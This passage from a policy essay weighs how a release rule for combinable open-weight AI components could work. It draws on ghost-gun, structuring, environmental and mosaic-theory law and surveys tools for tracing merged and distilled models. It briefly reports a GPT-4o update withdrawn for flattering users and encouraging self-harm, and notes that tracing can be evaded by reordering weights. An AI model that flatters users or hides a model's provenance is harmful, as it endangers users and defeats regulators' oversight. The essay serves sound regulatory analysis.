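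The Act also treats one part, the frame or receiver, as a firearm by itself because that part holds the firing mechanism. The Court allowed ATF to include some unfinished frames, such as one a novice could complete in minutes by removing plastic tabs and drilling a few holes. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* explains that if a frame is made of several modules, the maker must mark the outermost housing.

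The base model is the closest AI equivalent of a frame, and a rule that focused on base models could leave most adapters unregulated. If a mixture-of-experts model were published in pieces, the regulator could focus on the shared attention weights, which every expert module needs. But strong base models are already public, so this approach could only affect better ones, and it would miss a narrow module with a dangerous skill.

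### Iraq's supergun

Parts can also pass inspection because the buyer lies about their purpose. In the late 1980s, Iraq hired the Canadian artillery engineer Gerald Bull to build a gun with a one-metre bore and a barrel about 150 metres long. Two British companies, Sheffield Forgemasters and Walter Somers, made steel sections for the barrel, which the paperwork described as pipes for the petrochemical industry. In April 1990 customs officers seized eight sections at Teesport, in north-east England, but many others had already reached Iraq.

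Nicholas Ridley, the trade secretary, told Parliament that month that the companies had asked in 1988 whether they needed export licences, and his department had said they did not. In the same debate Hal Miller, a member of Parliament, said he had passed on Walter Somers's suspicions to the government two years earlier. The warning thus came from people who had seen the whole order and found it odd for pipework, and an inspector who examined only one steel tube would have learned much less.

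Nobody finished the full-size gun. Bull, its designer, was murdered in March 1990, and authorities in several other countries stopped further parts on their way to Iraq. The effect of the seizures is hard to separate from the effect of losing Bull, but the gun could not be fired with sections of its barrel missing.

### What weights lack

A manufacturer like Walter Somers receives orders that give specifications, a quantity and a customer's name, so it can report a strange one. The publisher of an open encoder receives no orders. End-use statements don't work either, because anyone can download the weights without giving a reason. Stopping a few sections of the barrel could keep the gun from working, but one download of an encoder supplies unlimited copies, so limiting the quantity or stopping most of the copies would achieve little.

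Export law largely does not control what is already public. The European Union's list exempts most software "in the public domain", and the American regulations exclude published software. Both exclusions protect ordinary research and open-source work. They also mean that publishing a component's weights removes it from most of the controls that might have applied to a private transfer.

A release rule could still borrow the technical tests, such as measuring a part by the performance of the system it completes, or asking how much time and skill the assembly takes. But regulators would have to apply these tests before publication, without knowing who will assemble the parts. Mistakes would also be harder to correct. An export agency that misjudges a valve can refuse the next shipment, but tightening the test after misjudging an encoder would affect only later encoders. The first would remain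 available for any combination people devise afterwards.

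## How does the law treat activity split to stay under a threshold?

Export agencies mostly judge items before they leave the country. Other areas of law address people who split something to keep each piece below a legal threshold. Some of these laws punish deliberate splitting, while others add the pieces together regardless of intent. American law also has a looser kind of reasoning, known as mosaic theory, based on what the pieces amount to together. It is the most contested of these approaches, but the others mostly require a person, buyer or purpose that connects the pieces, and unconnected publishers of model components share none of these.

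### Cash deposits under $10,000

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. A customer could try to avoid a report by making two smaller deposits, so the regulations add some transactions together. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a bank must treat several transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in either cash in or cash out during one business day. Weekend deposits count as Monday's. The *Aggregation* section on eCFR also treats all of a bank's domestic branches as one institution.

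Sometimes the bank has to decide whether separate customers count as the "same person." In an example from *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation* (2012), by FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau, employees of two companies with a common owner deposit $6,000 and $5,000 on the same day. If the bank has determined that the companies are not independent, it should report a single deposit of $11,000. One sign that companies are not independent is that the owner regularly uses one company's account to pay another's expenses.

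A customer can still stay under the daily threshold by spreading deposits over several days. Five daily deposits of $9,000 trigger no report, although they add up to $45,000. In 1986 Congress therefore made the splitting itself a crime, known as structuring. Section 5324 of the U.S. Code, *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, forbids splitting transactions over any number of days "for the purpose of evading" the report, or helping someone else to do so.

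### What does the splitter have to know?

In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a casino in Reno, Nevada. He returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him that it had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check for any amount without a report. It lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. The banks also had to report large cash transactions, so Ratzlaf bought a series of checks, each for less than $10,000 and from a different bank. Prosecutors charged Ratzlaf, his wife and the casino employee with structuring.

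Ratzlaf admitted he had split the money to avoid the reports. But the penalty at the time applied only to someone "willfully violating" the law, and he argued that he hadn't known splitting was illegal. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the government had to prove he knew. The majority thought people could have innocent reasons for splitting transactions. A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 in cash to the bank twice a week to lower the risk of a tax audit, and someone else might fear that a bank's report would attract burglars.

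Congress reversed the effect of the decision later that year by giving structuring its own penalty clause without the word "willfully". The clause now applies to "whoever violates this section", according to FindLaw's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, and allows up to five years in prison. Prosecutors still have to prove that the person knew about the report and meant to avoid it, but they no longer have to prove that the person knew splitting was a crime. The shopkeeper would probably be guilty today, even though she earned the money legally.

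Drafters of a release rule for AI models would face the same choice. If the rule required proof that a developer knew splitting was illegal, a developer who got careless legal advice might escape liability. Without that requirement, the rule would also cover a developer who split a harmless model just to avoid the delay of a review.

### Adding up pieces without bad intent

Under European environmental law, the test for splitting a project is its effect, regardless of the developer's intent. A 1985 directive requires governments to assess projects likely to have significant effects on the environment. Ireland had exempted projects below a certain size in several categories, including peat extraction and forestry. The European Commission took Ireland to court and won in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (Case C-392/96, 1999).

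In its summary of *Case C-392/96*, the European Court of Justice says that developers must not be able to get round the directive by splitting projects. If a country ignores cumulative effects, "all projects of a certain type may escape" environmental assessment even when their combined effects are significant. Suppose the threshold is 50 hectares and five landowners each dig peat from 40 hectares of the same bog. Together they dig up 200 hectares without an assessment, and the damage is the same as if one company had divided the work on purpose. Because the projects all affect the same bog, it makes little difference whether the landowners know each other.

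The court also objected to judging projects by size alone. Even a small project can do serious harm in a sensitive place, as the environmental news service edie puts it. A threshold based on training compute has a similar weakness, because it would miss a small module that supplied the one skill a dangerous project lacked.

Public procurement law considers a single buyer's split purchases together. European public bodies must open contracts above certain values to competition, and they may not subdivide a purchase in a way that avoids the rules unless they have objective reasons. For example, if the threshold is €200,000, a city that needs €300,000 worth of school furniture can't avoid a competition by ordering desks and chairs separately for €150,000 each. The ban on subdividing applies even if the buyer didn't intend to avoid the rules, whereas a method of estimating a contract's value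 is forbidden if the buyer chose it with that intention.

The buyer must normally add together what all its departments need, but a department that is independently responsible for its own purchasing can count its purchases separately. For regular purchases, the buyer usually adds up twelve months of contracts. Two cities that each buy €150,000 of furniture stay below the threshold because neither is buying for the other.

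### Harmless facts that reveal a secret

Intelligence agencies have long known that individually unimportant facts can reveal something important when combined. David Pozen's *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005) traces how the US government has used this idea, called mosaic theory, to refuse requests for documents.

*CIA v. Sims* (1985) is an early Supreme Court example. Two people had asked the CIA who took part in MKULTRA, a Cold War research programme on controlling human behaviour. The Court allowed the agency to withhold the researchers' names. It also allowed the agency to withhold the names of some of their universities and other institutions, because an outsider might use an institution's name to identify a researcher. The Court gave the agency's director wide discretion to judge such risks.

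Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets a more precise test for classifying a compilation of unclassified items. The compilation must reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the usual standards for classification and that the individual items don't already reveal. For example, a list of supply flights and a list of fuel purchases might each be unclassified, but together they could reveal the location of a secret base.

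Pozen considers the theory "essentially valid" but objects to how agencies have applied it, especially after the September 2001 attacks. The agencies' claims were often unfalsifiable, since an agency can nearly always imagine an enemy who holds the missing pieces. Pozen also found the claims open to abuse and in tension with the Freedom of Information Act, and called for closer scrutiny by judges. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, similarly separates the idea that small facts can add up, which few people dispute, from the way the government usually uses it, which is to argue for keeping a particular fact secret.

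The usual defence of official discretion is that a judge doesn't know what an adversary already knows. That is a good reason to listen to the agency, but it doesn't show that the agency is right about a given document. Some claims may be checkable. According to an appeals court opinion by Judge Williams, the FBI's director in 1982 described a test called "Operation Mosaic" involving seemingly innocuous information released under the Act. Such a test could at least show whether someone can assemble the secret from the pieces.

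### When does watching someone become a search?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to conduct a search. Following a car along a public road has traditionally not counted as a search. Kerr (2012) explains in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* that courts used to judge each step of an investigation separately, so if no single step was a search, the whole investigation wasn't one either.

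A federal appeals court departed from this in *United States v. Maynard* (2010), holding that police conducted a search when they tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. The court reasoned that anyone might have seen a particular trip, but no stranger would have seen all of them. A woman's visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about her, but it reveals much more if she goes to a baby shop a few weeks later.

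The Supreme Court decided the same case as *United States v. Jones* (2012). The majority avoided the question by ruling that attaching the GPS device was a trespass on the car. But five justices supported some form of mosaic reasoning in separate opinions. Justice Alito, writing for four of them, asked whether the tracking went beyond what people expect of the police. Justice Sotomayor asked whether it let the government learn about someone's private life "more or less at will". In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court held that obtaining seven days of a suspect's phone location records was a search, and left open whether a shorter period would be.

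One objection to counting the pieces together comes from Judge Sentelle, quoted in a Lawfare essay. He argued that a driver's expectation of privacy on the highway is zero, and that any number of zeros adds up to zero. This assumes that each piece contributes independently. Two model components can each be useless without the other but valuable together, and location records can be related in the same way.

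Kerr's objection is more practical. He accepts that the theory responds to a real problem, because computers have made it cheap to follow people for weeks. But he doubts that courts can decide which observations to group together. Suppose seven days of tracking count as a search:

- The police follow someone for five days, give up, and follow the same person for three more days a few years later. Is that eight days?
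- State police follow a suspect for five days and federal agents then do so for another five. Do the two investigations count together?
- A device records a car's location only once a month. Does one reading amount to a month of surveillance?

Kerr thinks the technology would be obsolete before judges settled such questions. He would rather have courts decide that a given technique is always a search, or that it never is, in which case legislatures should regulate it.

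Defenders of the mosaic theory have tried to draw a line. Slobogin, a law professor, drafted a statute with different requirements for different lengths of surveillance, although Kerr points out that this shows what a legislature could do, not how judges should read the Constitution. *Machine Learning and the Fourth Amendment* (2014) describes how the computer scientist Steven Bellovin and colleagues tried to use machine learning to find the point at which a mosaic forms. A Cato Institute essay calls Kerr's objections forceful but argues that some shift towards mosaic reasoning will be needed to keep the Fourth Amendment effective. Tokson's *The "Mosaic Theory" and the Aftermath of Carpenter* (2020) notes that after *Carpenter*, some lower courts accepted the theory and others rejected it.

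In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), the Supreme Court largely avoided the problem for phone location data by holding that obtaining even two hours of such records is a search. Police investigating a bank robbery had obtained two hours of Okello Chatrie's records from Google. An appeals panel had used mosaic reasoning against him, calling the records an "individual trip viewed in isolation", too little to reveal his habits, in a passage reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy. A minimum period would have raised questions much like Kerr's, such as whether the clock resets after half an hour and whether state and federal investigators each get their own allowance.

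The law firm Stevens & Lee suggests in *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy* that the ruling may in practice end mosaic theory in Fourth Amendment law. That seems plausible for phone records, where courts no longer need to decide how many days of records are too many. But the Court's reasoning still depended partly on the whole collection. The Court protected two hours of records because the police could pick any two hours from a database of nearly everywhere a person had been.

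### The doctrines compared

| Doctrine | Whose acts count together | Over what period | Does intent matter? | Who must show it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash reports | One person's, or those of linked companies | One business day | No | The bank, from what it knows |
| Structuring | The splitter's, with any helpers' | No fixed limit | Yes | Prosecutors |
| Environmental assessment | Anyone's, if the effects add up | No fixed limit | No | The authority, before approval |
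| Procurement | One buyer's | Often twelve months | Not for subdividing | The buyer, if it splits a purchase |
| Secrecy mosaic | Anyone's disclosures | No limit | No | The agency, though courts often defer to it |
| Surveillance mosaic | The police's, perhaps across agencies | Unsettled | No | The defendant |

Timing is easier to handle for published weights than for surveillance. Kerr asks whether a mosaic fades with time, but a component remains usable as long as someone has a copy. If a rule added together only releases made within one day or twelve months, a developer could wait between releases without losing anything, so a rule for components would need a long window or no time limit.

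### A developer who splits a model on purpose

Anti-structuring law suits this case well. A rule could forbid developers to publish a model in parts for the purpose of avoiding review, however long they waited between releases. Prosecutors could look for evidence of that purpose, such as plans to divide the model, instructions for joining the parts, or tests of the complete system. A ban on assisting would cover an outsider who agreed to publish the missing router, but not a stranger who later wrote one independently.

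If the rule considered purpose, legitimate modular projects such as FlexOlmo and EMO would not break it merely because their parts fit together. But a rule based only on purpose would give developers a reason to avoid writing down their plans, and perhaps to avoid testing the complete system.

Cash-reporting law also adds up transactions regardless of intent, which reduces the need to prove it. A release rule could count one developer's components together in the same way. FinCEN's approach to linked companies would help if the developer published half the model through a subsidiary. Procurement law's exception for independent departments suggests that the rule might not combine components from two laboratories that share an owner but decide separately what to train and release.

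### A third party who assembles the parts

Laws against structuring don't fit an independent assembler, who joins components that were already separate, or the publishers, who haven't split anything. A rule could instead treat the assembled model as a new release and judge it as a whole, at least if the assembler publishes it.

The surveillance version of mosaic theory is the closest precedent for regulating the assembler directly. It restricts the police who collect the observations, not the shops and neighbours who saw the suspect pass. Applied to models, it would restrict the person who brings the components together. Kerr's questions about grouping would be easier to answer here, because the assembler has built one system that a regulator can test. But if the parts remain separate programs that a language model calls when needed, it is much harder to say when a collection of downloads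 becomes a system.

### Publishers who don't know each other

Two unconnected teams that publish compatible components have no common owner, buyer or plan. A structuring charge would fail because neither team had the purpose of evading a threshold, and a rule that added up each publisher's releases would count the two teams separately. Only mosaic reasoning would cover them, because it depends on what the pieces can do together, regardless of who supplied them. Secrecy law applies this reasoning to information, and the Irish case applies much the same reasoning to environmental damage, though courts don't call it mosaic theory in that context.

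Punishing either team would make little sense. A regulator could only refuse permission to release the later component, as an agency withholds a document that would reveal too much when combined with those already released.

Pozen's criticism applies strongly here, because almost any encoder or adapter might be dangerous in some combination that an official could imagine. The test in Executive Order 13526 suggests a way to limit officials' discretion. The regulator would have to identify a specific combination and show that it crosses the threshold but that its parts alone do not. A secrecy agency often can't explain a mosaic publicly without revealing the secret, but an AI regulator could usually build the combination and show a court its score.

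This would work only for components that already exist. Refusing the first team's component because a matching one might follow would rest on the kind of unfalsifiable claim Pozen warns about. Kerr's alternative, treating a technique as always or never a search, would avoid the guesswork but suits components poorly. Police can follow an "always" rule by asking for a warrant each time they want someone's phone records, but a regulator that applied one to adapters would have to review every adapter, however harmless. A "never" rule would let both teams publish.

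## What could a release rule for combinations require, and could it be enforced?

A legislature could choose from at least five rules that fall between reviewing every adapter and reviewing none. They put the duty on different people, and each misses some combinations. Enforcement depends heavily on the method used to combine the parts. Existing tools can often trace merged weights to their parent models, but they can't reliably identify the teacher models behind a distilled one.

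### Five candidate rules

- Publisher total: each publisher keeps a list of everything it has released, including through subsidiaries. Before adding a component, it builds the best system it can from its own list and tests that system. If the result crosses the threshold, the new component stays closed.
- Complement test: before release, the publisher joins the component to the best compatible components that anyone has published, and tests the result. The regulator judges the total score, the marginal contribution or both.
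- Base-model rule: anyone who trains a general base model above the threshold keeps its weights closed. Encoders, adapters and other parts are free to publish without a test.
- Assembler's duty: whoever joins components and distributes the result must name the components and test the result as a new model. The original publishers have no duty to test combinations.
- Safety margin: publishers test each release alone, but the regulator sets the threshold below the level it considers dangerous, to leave room for what recombination might add.

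### Four hard examples

Suppose a laboratory that makes no language models publishes a vision encoder, and a hobbyist publishes a maths adapter for an open base model. A company fine-tunes the same base model for chemistry and publishes the full model, whose outputs others could use to train their own models.

The last example is the narrow module from the earlier ten-step project. With today's best open model, it completes the project 35% of the time, which is below the regulator's limit of 50%. With next year's best open model, it will complete the project 82% of the time.

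| Rule | Vision encoder | Maths adapter | Chemistry teacher | Delayed module |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher total | No extra test | No extra test | Test with the company's other models | No extra test, unless the same publisher makes the later base |
| Complement test | Test on open language models | Test on its base and with other adapters | Test by merging or distilling | Passes at 35%; next year's base fails at 82% |
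| Base-model rule | Free | Free | Closed only if it contains a restricted base | Free; next year's base may stay closed |
| Assembler's duty | Free; whoever releases the joined model tests it | Free; whoever releases a merge tests it | Free; whoever releases the student tests it | Free; no test if someone joins the parts privately |
| Safety margin | Passes | Passes | Closed if its score falls within the margin | Passes |

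Only the complement test would check this encoder in combination with a language model before publication. A publisher total would treat identical encoders differently, because only a company that also made language models would have to test the two together. The complement test needs a stated budget, because a LLaVA-style test costs far less than a serious builder would spend.

The base-model rule suits the maths adapter best, since most of the capability usually comes from the base. It would fail for an adapter that carried a dangerous skill the base lacked.

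The chemistry teacher is a complete model, so an ordinary test already shows much of what it can do, and a safety margin is most useful here. Testing it as a teacher would take a distillation run. Merging it into an open model from the same base could substitute for that run, using less compute, and would give a rough lower estimate, since good distillation tends to keep slightly more of a specialist's gains than merging does.

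It is hard to say how wide a safety margin should be. BAR's assembled model scored about 10 points above its best single-expert model, while Sakana AI's Japanese maths merge scored 22 points above its best parent. No margin would catch a module that scores zero on its own, and a wide margin would keep many harmless complete models closed.

The delayed module passes every test before its release. The complement test would then require the publisher of next year's base, who may have had nothing to do with the module, to find it among millions of files and keep the base closed because of it. The base-model rule would help only if the new base was above the general threshold. The assembler's duty would cover anyone who distributed the pair, but someone who wanted to misuse the pair would have no reason to distribute it.

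A publisher could keep control by offering the module through a website and withdrawing it when a better base appeared. Split deployment is a partial version of this, in which the publisher keeps some of a model's layers on its own server. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 16 unsolved problems, warns that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden portions of small models. Researchers don't yet know how much harder this gets with larger ones.

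### Measures besides a threshold

UK AISI groups safety measures for open-weight models into safeguards inside the model, tools released with it, and procedures. Its researchers consider it especially important to filter harmful material out of training data and to conduct full-access audits, in which auditors can modify the model as well as query it. A complement test would fit well into such an audit.

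A milder rule for base models could let a publisher release a strong general base if certain dangerous subjects had been filtered out of its training data. Researchers at the Institute, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford found that filtering could resist hostile fine-tuning over ten times better than defences added after training. But combinations can undermine this too. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper. A search tool or a specialist model could supply the missing knowledge in the same way.

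### How many combinations are there?

With n components there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples. A thousand components give 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. If each test took one GPU hour at $2, testing every pair would cost about $1 million and testing every triple about $332 million. One more component would add 1,000 pairs and 499,500 triples.

Public collections are far larger. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counts 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, with roughly 180 to 210 more each day. Those models alone form about 11.5 billion possible pairs. Each pair can be merged in many ways, and Sakana AI's researchers ran 1,000 trials to find one good recipe for merging three models. Casper and colleagues list testing thousands of models as an open problem, even when each model is tested separately.

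Most pairs are not worth testing because weights from different bases rarely merge. If the thousand components came from 20 bases, 50 from each, only 24,500 pairs would share a base. Testing only those pairs would miss many combinations involving encoders, teachers and separate programs, which can work with models built on any base.

A regulator could instead test each component only with the leading base models. Five bases and a thousand components would need at most 5,000 tests, and fewer if some components are adapters, since an adapter usually fits only one base. This would cover the encoder and the ten-step module. But it would underestimate pairs like the maths and code adapters in *LoRA Soups*, which together improved the base model by more than the sum of their separate gains. The regulator could cover some of these pairs by shortlisting the best three public components for each of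 ten risky skills and testing combinations of them. Those 30 components make 435 pairs and 4,060 triples.

Family trees of models might help choose what to test. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) estimated models' scores on one benchmark by averaging the scores of their nearest relatives. The method worked surprisingly well in a family of 17,500 models, only 300 of which had known scores. The estimates would be least reliable for a component with a new dangerous skill, because its relatives would lack that skill.

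### What do public hubs hold?

Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) report in *modelDNA* that Hugging Face had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. The clearest component counts, mentioned earlier, are nearly 30,000 merged models and hundreds of thousands of low-rank adapters. Merges would be about 1% of the total, although the counts come from different dates and omit unlabelled merges. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* and also found merges considerably rarer than other derivatives.

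Horwitz and colleagues found that merging is about 35 times more common in language models than in computer vision models. Merged language models also had 30% more influence, measured by the downloads of their descendants, than unmerged models from the same parents.

A hub that relied on uploaders' descriptions would miss much of this activity. More than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no parent model listed. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96% had at least one important field missing or wrong. Even totals for a single family differ widely. According to Fortune (2026), Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives. That is about twice Hugging Face's figure, though Alibaba may be counting models on other sites.

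Duties written into licences also tend to be dropped from derived models. Laufer and colleagues examined about 320,000 links between parent and derived models and found that the licence changed in 15% of them, usually to a less restrictive one. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include its terms, but when publishers changed the licence, they most often chose one with no such conditions. A rule requiring each publisher to pass safety duties to the next would probably have the same problem. Models can also be several steps removed from the original. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) finds that 7% of downloads go to models at least two steps away.

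### Tracing merged weights

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool directly compares samples of a model's weights with samples from 37 known base models. It reads them from fixed positions in the model's files, usually 100 to 300 megabytes out of about 15 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights. This takes about two minutes and needs no graphics processor. In a test on 13 models with documented parents, it chose the right parent from eight candidates every time. It also made no false matches in 107 comparisons between unrelated families.

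The tool can sometimes recover a merge's recipe as well. Suppose one parent has the value 1.4 at some position, the other has 0.8, and the merged model has 1.16. The first parent's share is then

(1.16 − 0.8) / (1.4 − 0.8) = 0.6.

The tool finds the proportions that best fit about 500,000 positions at once. Monarch-7B's publisher had merged three models in proportions of 36%, 34% and 30%, and the tool recovered 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. It still labelled the result ambiguous, because the merging method had randomly dropped many weight changes, and this noise made ordinary fine-tuning hard to rule out.

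Recovering a recipe also requires a list of suspected parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left a model's true parent off the list, the tool assigned a 44% share to a grandparent, though it correctly did not classify the model as a merge.

A developer can defeat the direct comparisons by reordering or rotating the weights. The tool has one measure designed to survive such changes, but Bin Adil and Aamir don't claim it can stop a developer determined to evade it. Some methods for making weights unmergeable rely on similar changes, so requiring those methods could make models harder to trace.

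Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, offer a statistical test of whether two models were trained independently. If the models began training from separate random weights, the order of the neurons in one is unrelated to the order in the other, so shuffling one model's neurons should not systematically make the match worse. Suppose a tester shuffles them 999 times and the original order matches better than every shuffle. The chance of this happening with independent models is 1 in 1,000.

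The test identified all 69 related pairs among 210 pairs of models with the Llama 2 design. One of these models started from Llama 2 and was then trained on another 750 billion tokens. A second version of the test resists deliberate reordering and works on models with different designs, but its probabilities are not exact. It can also find which parts two models share. Zhu and colleagues used it to identify the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta had reused in a smaller model, and a regulator might find a copied expert module the same way.

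Comparing how models process inputs can also reveal merging. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that several such methods linked Sakana AI's Japanese maths merge to its three parent models. However, all three parents came from Mistral 7B, so some of the similarity may reflect their common ancestor. A regulator would need further evidence to identify the exact parents.

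### Tracing distilled models

Comparing weights cannot identify a distilled model's teacher, because the student contains none of the teacher's weights. Zhu and colleagues' definition counts a student and its teacher as independent if they started from different random weights.

Behavioural tests are more promising. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses 40 multiple-choice questions that a source model consistently gets wrong in an unusual way. A model that repeats those mistakes is probably related to the source. When set to wrongly match 1% of unrelated pairs, the test found 87.8% of related pairs in a collection that included merged and distilled models. But a distilled model that starts from the source's weights should be much easier to match than one trained only on the source's answers. Zhang and colleagues also did not test whether the method works when developers change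 a model's answers to avoid detection.

*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares the words that models favour internally when they answer 250 fixed questions. For each of five students of DeepSeek's R1, the method ranked the student's original base among its top two candidates, but it did not identify R1 as the teacher. Models trained independently on identical data also scored as more similar (0.48) than fine-tunes of a shared base (0.39). After a correction for vocabulary, the scores were close, at 0.35 and 0.33. A high similarity score could therefore lead a regulator to accuse a developer who had only used the same public data.

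Publishers can also train a model before release to give a secret response to a particular prompt, which reveals the model's origin. In *DNF* (2026), one such mark that used rare tokens fully survived two further rounds of fine-tuning, while another disappeared. Marks with rare triggers also survived merging better. Marks only help when publishers agree to add them, and Casper and colleagues report that common changes, including merging, can make some marks undetectable.

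### What could a hub check?

A hub could ask uploaders to name the components they used, then check the weights against that declaration. This is much easier than discovering an undeclared merge, because the uploader supplies the list of components. Horwitz and colleagues estimate that there are more than 100,000 new uploads a month. At two minutes each, checking them would take about 3,300 hours a month, which five computers running continuously could handle.

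Errors would be a bigger problem than computation. Suppose 100 of those 100,000 uploads secretly derive from a restricted model. A behavioural test with Stemma's error rates would find about 88 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so only 8% of its matches would be right. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool made no false matches, but 107 comparisons are too few to rule out a false-match rate of nearly 3%. A hub should therefore use a match to start an investigation, not to remove a model automatically.

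The uploader would also need a way to contest the evidence. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported that one of Huawei's models closely resembled Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, with a correlation of 0.927 on one measure of the weights. Unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied copying Alibaba's model. The analysis went offline, and no neutral body could repeat it. A regulator could prevent such a deadlock by keeping the weights, the test and scores from unrelated models for comparison.

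The five rules depend on tracing to different degrees:

- A safety margin needs no tracing, because each model faces its own test.
- The base-model rule needs a comparison only with a short list of restricted bases, in case someone leaks or copies one.
- A publisher total depends more on knowing who controls each account, since a developer could open several.
- The complement test needs a good search for compatible parts.
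- The assembler's duty depends most on tracing, because an assembler who wants to avoid testing can present a merge as an ordinary fine-tune.

Hubs also can't see what people assemble privately or share elsewhere. An assembler could publish only a merge recipe, a short text file that lets others download the parts and combine them at home. To cover this, the assembler's duty would have to apply to sharing instructions as well as models, which would restrict ordinary technical writing far more.

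UK AISI compares tracing tools to fingerprinting in criminal investigations because both are useful even though people can avoid them with some effort. It thinks the main obstacle is building the tools into the sites that distribute models. Casper and colleagues reviewed the reports for ten of the most downloaded model families released in 2025. None mentioned provenance methods, and only gpt-oss's developers reported testing a version they had tampered with.

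### Should publishers bear the burden?

The argument for testing before publication is that nobody can recall published weights. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If a regulator wrongly holds back an encoder, the publisher can still release it later, but a wrongly approved encoder stays public. This is a good reason for caution, but only with components that add something new.

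Özcan and colleagues add that the lack of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, because capabilities are changing quickly. Petropoulos and colleagues think restrictions could even protect openness, since one serious incident might turn the public against open models altogether.

Supporters of openness can reply that a rule about combinations would be too vague. Publishers need to know before release what the law requires, and "the best public complements" could mean almost anything. The regulator could publish a dated list of base models, a computing budget and a set of tests. The list would give publishers certainty, but a dishonest publisher could design a component to work badly with the listed bases and well with another. To guard against this, the regulator would need to keep some tests secret or change the list often, which would bring back some of the uncertainty.

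A related objection is that it seems unfair to hold an encoder's publisher liable for a system that a stranger builds two years later. A law could end the publisher's liability once the component passes the required tests, but still require the publisher to stop offering it if the regulator later finds a dangerous combination. UK AISI notes that halting downloads can still slow the spread of a model. Withdrawing the component would be a small burden on the publisher, but it would only partly solve the problem of the delayed module.

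Restriction would also limit research. Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's release of R1 let independent safety researchers study a model close to the frontier, and that keeping some models closed could hinder science or concentrate power. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) attributes the growth of open models partly to lower costs and to people's wish for more control over how AI works. Özcan and colleagues' proposal for verified access would preserve some of the research, but somebody would have to run and pay for the access system, which would favour university laboratories over hobbyists without credentials.

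Research on combinations needs particular protection. A team that publishes a merged model to demonstrate a danger would count as an assembler under the proposed duty. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers use legal terms or technical obstacles that hinder good-faith safety tests. If the law required publishers to test their components with other companies' models, it would also have to give them the right to run those tests.

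The cost of compliance depends on how thorough the tests are. The Qwen family gains about 200 new derivatives a day. Testing each with five bases, for one GPU hour per base, would cost about $2,000 a day, which a hub or government could pay on hobbyists' behalf. In its tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least $1 million for computing. Nobody could afford to test 200 components a day on that scale, so the regulator would have to use cheap tests to choose the few that get a full test. The cheap tests would be most likely to miss a component that becomes dangerous only after skilled and expensive work.
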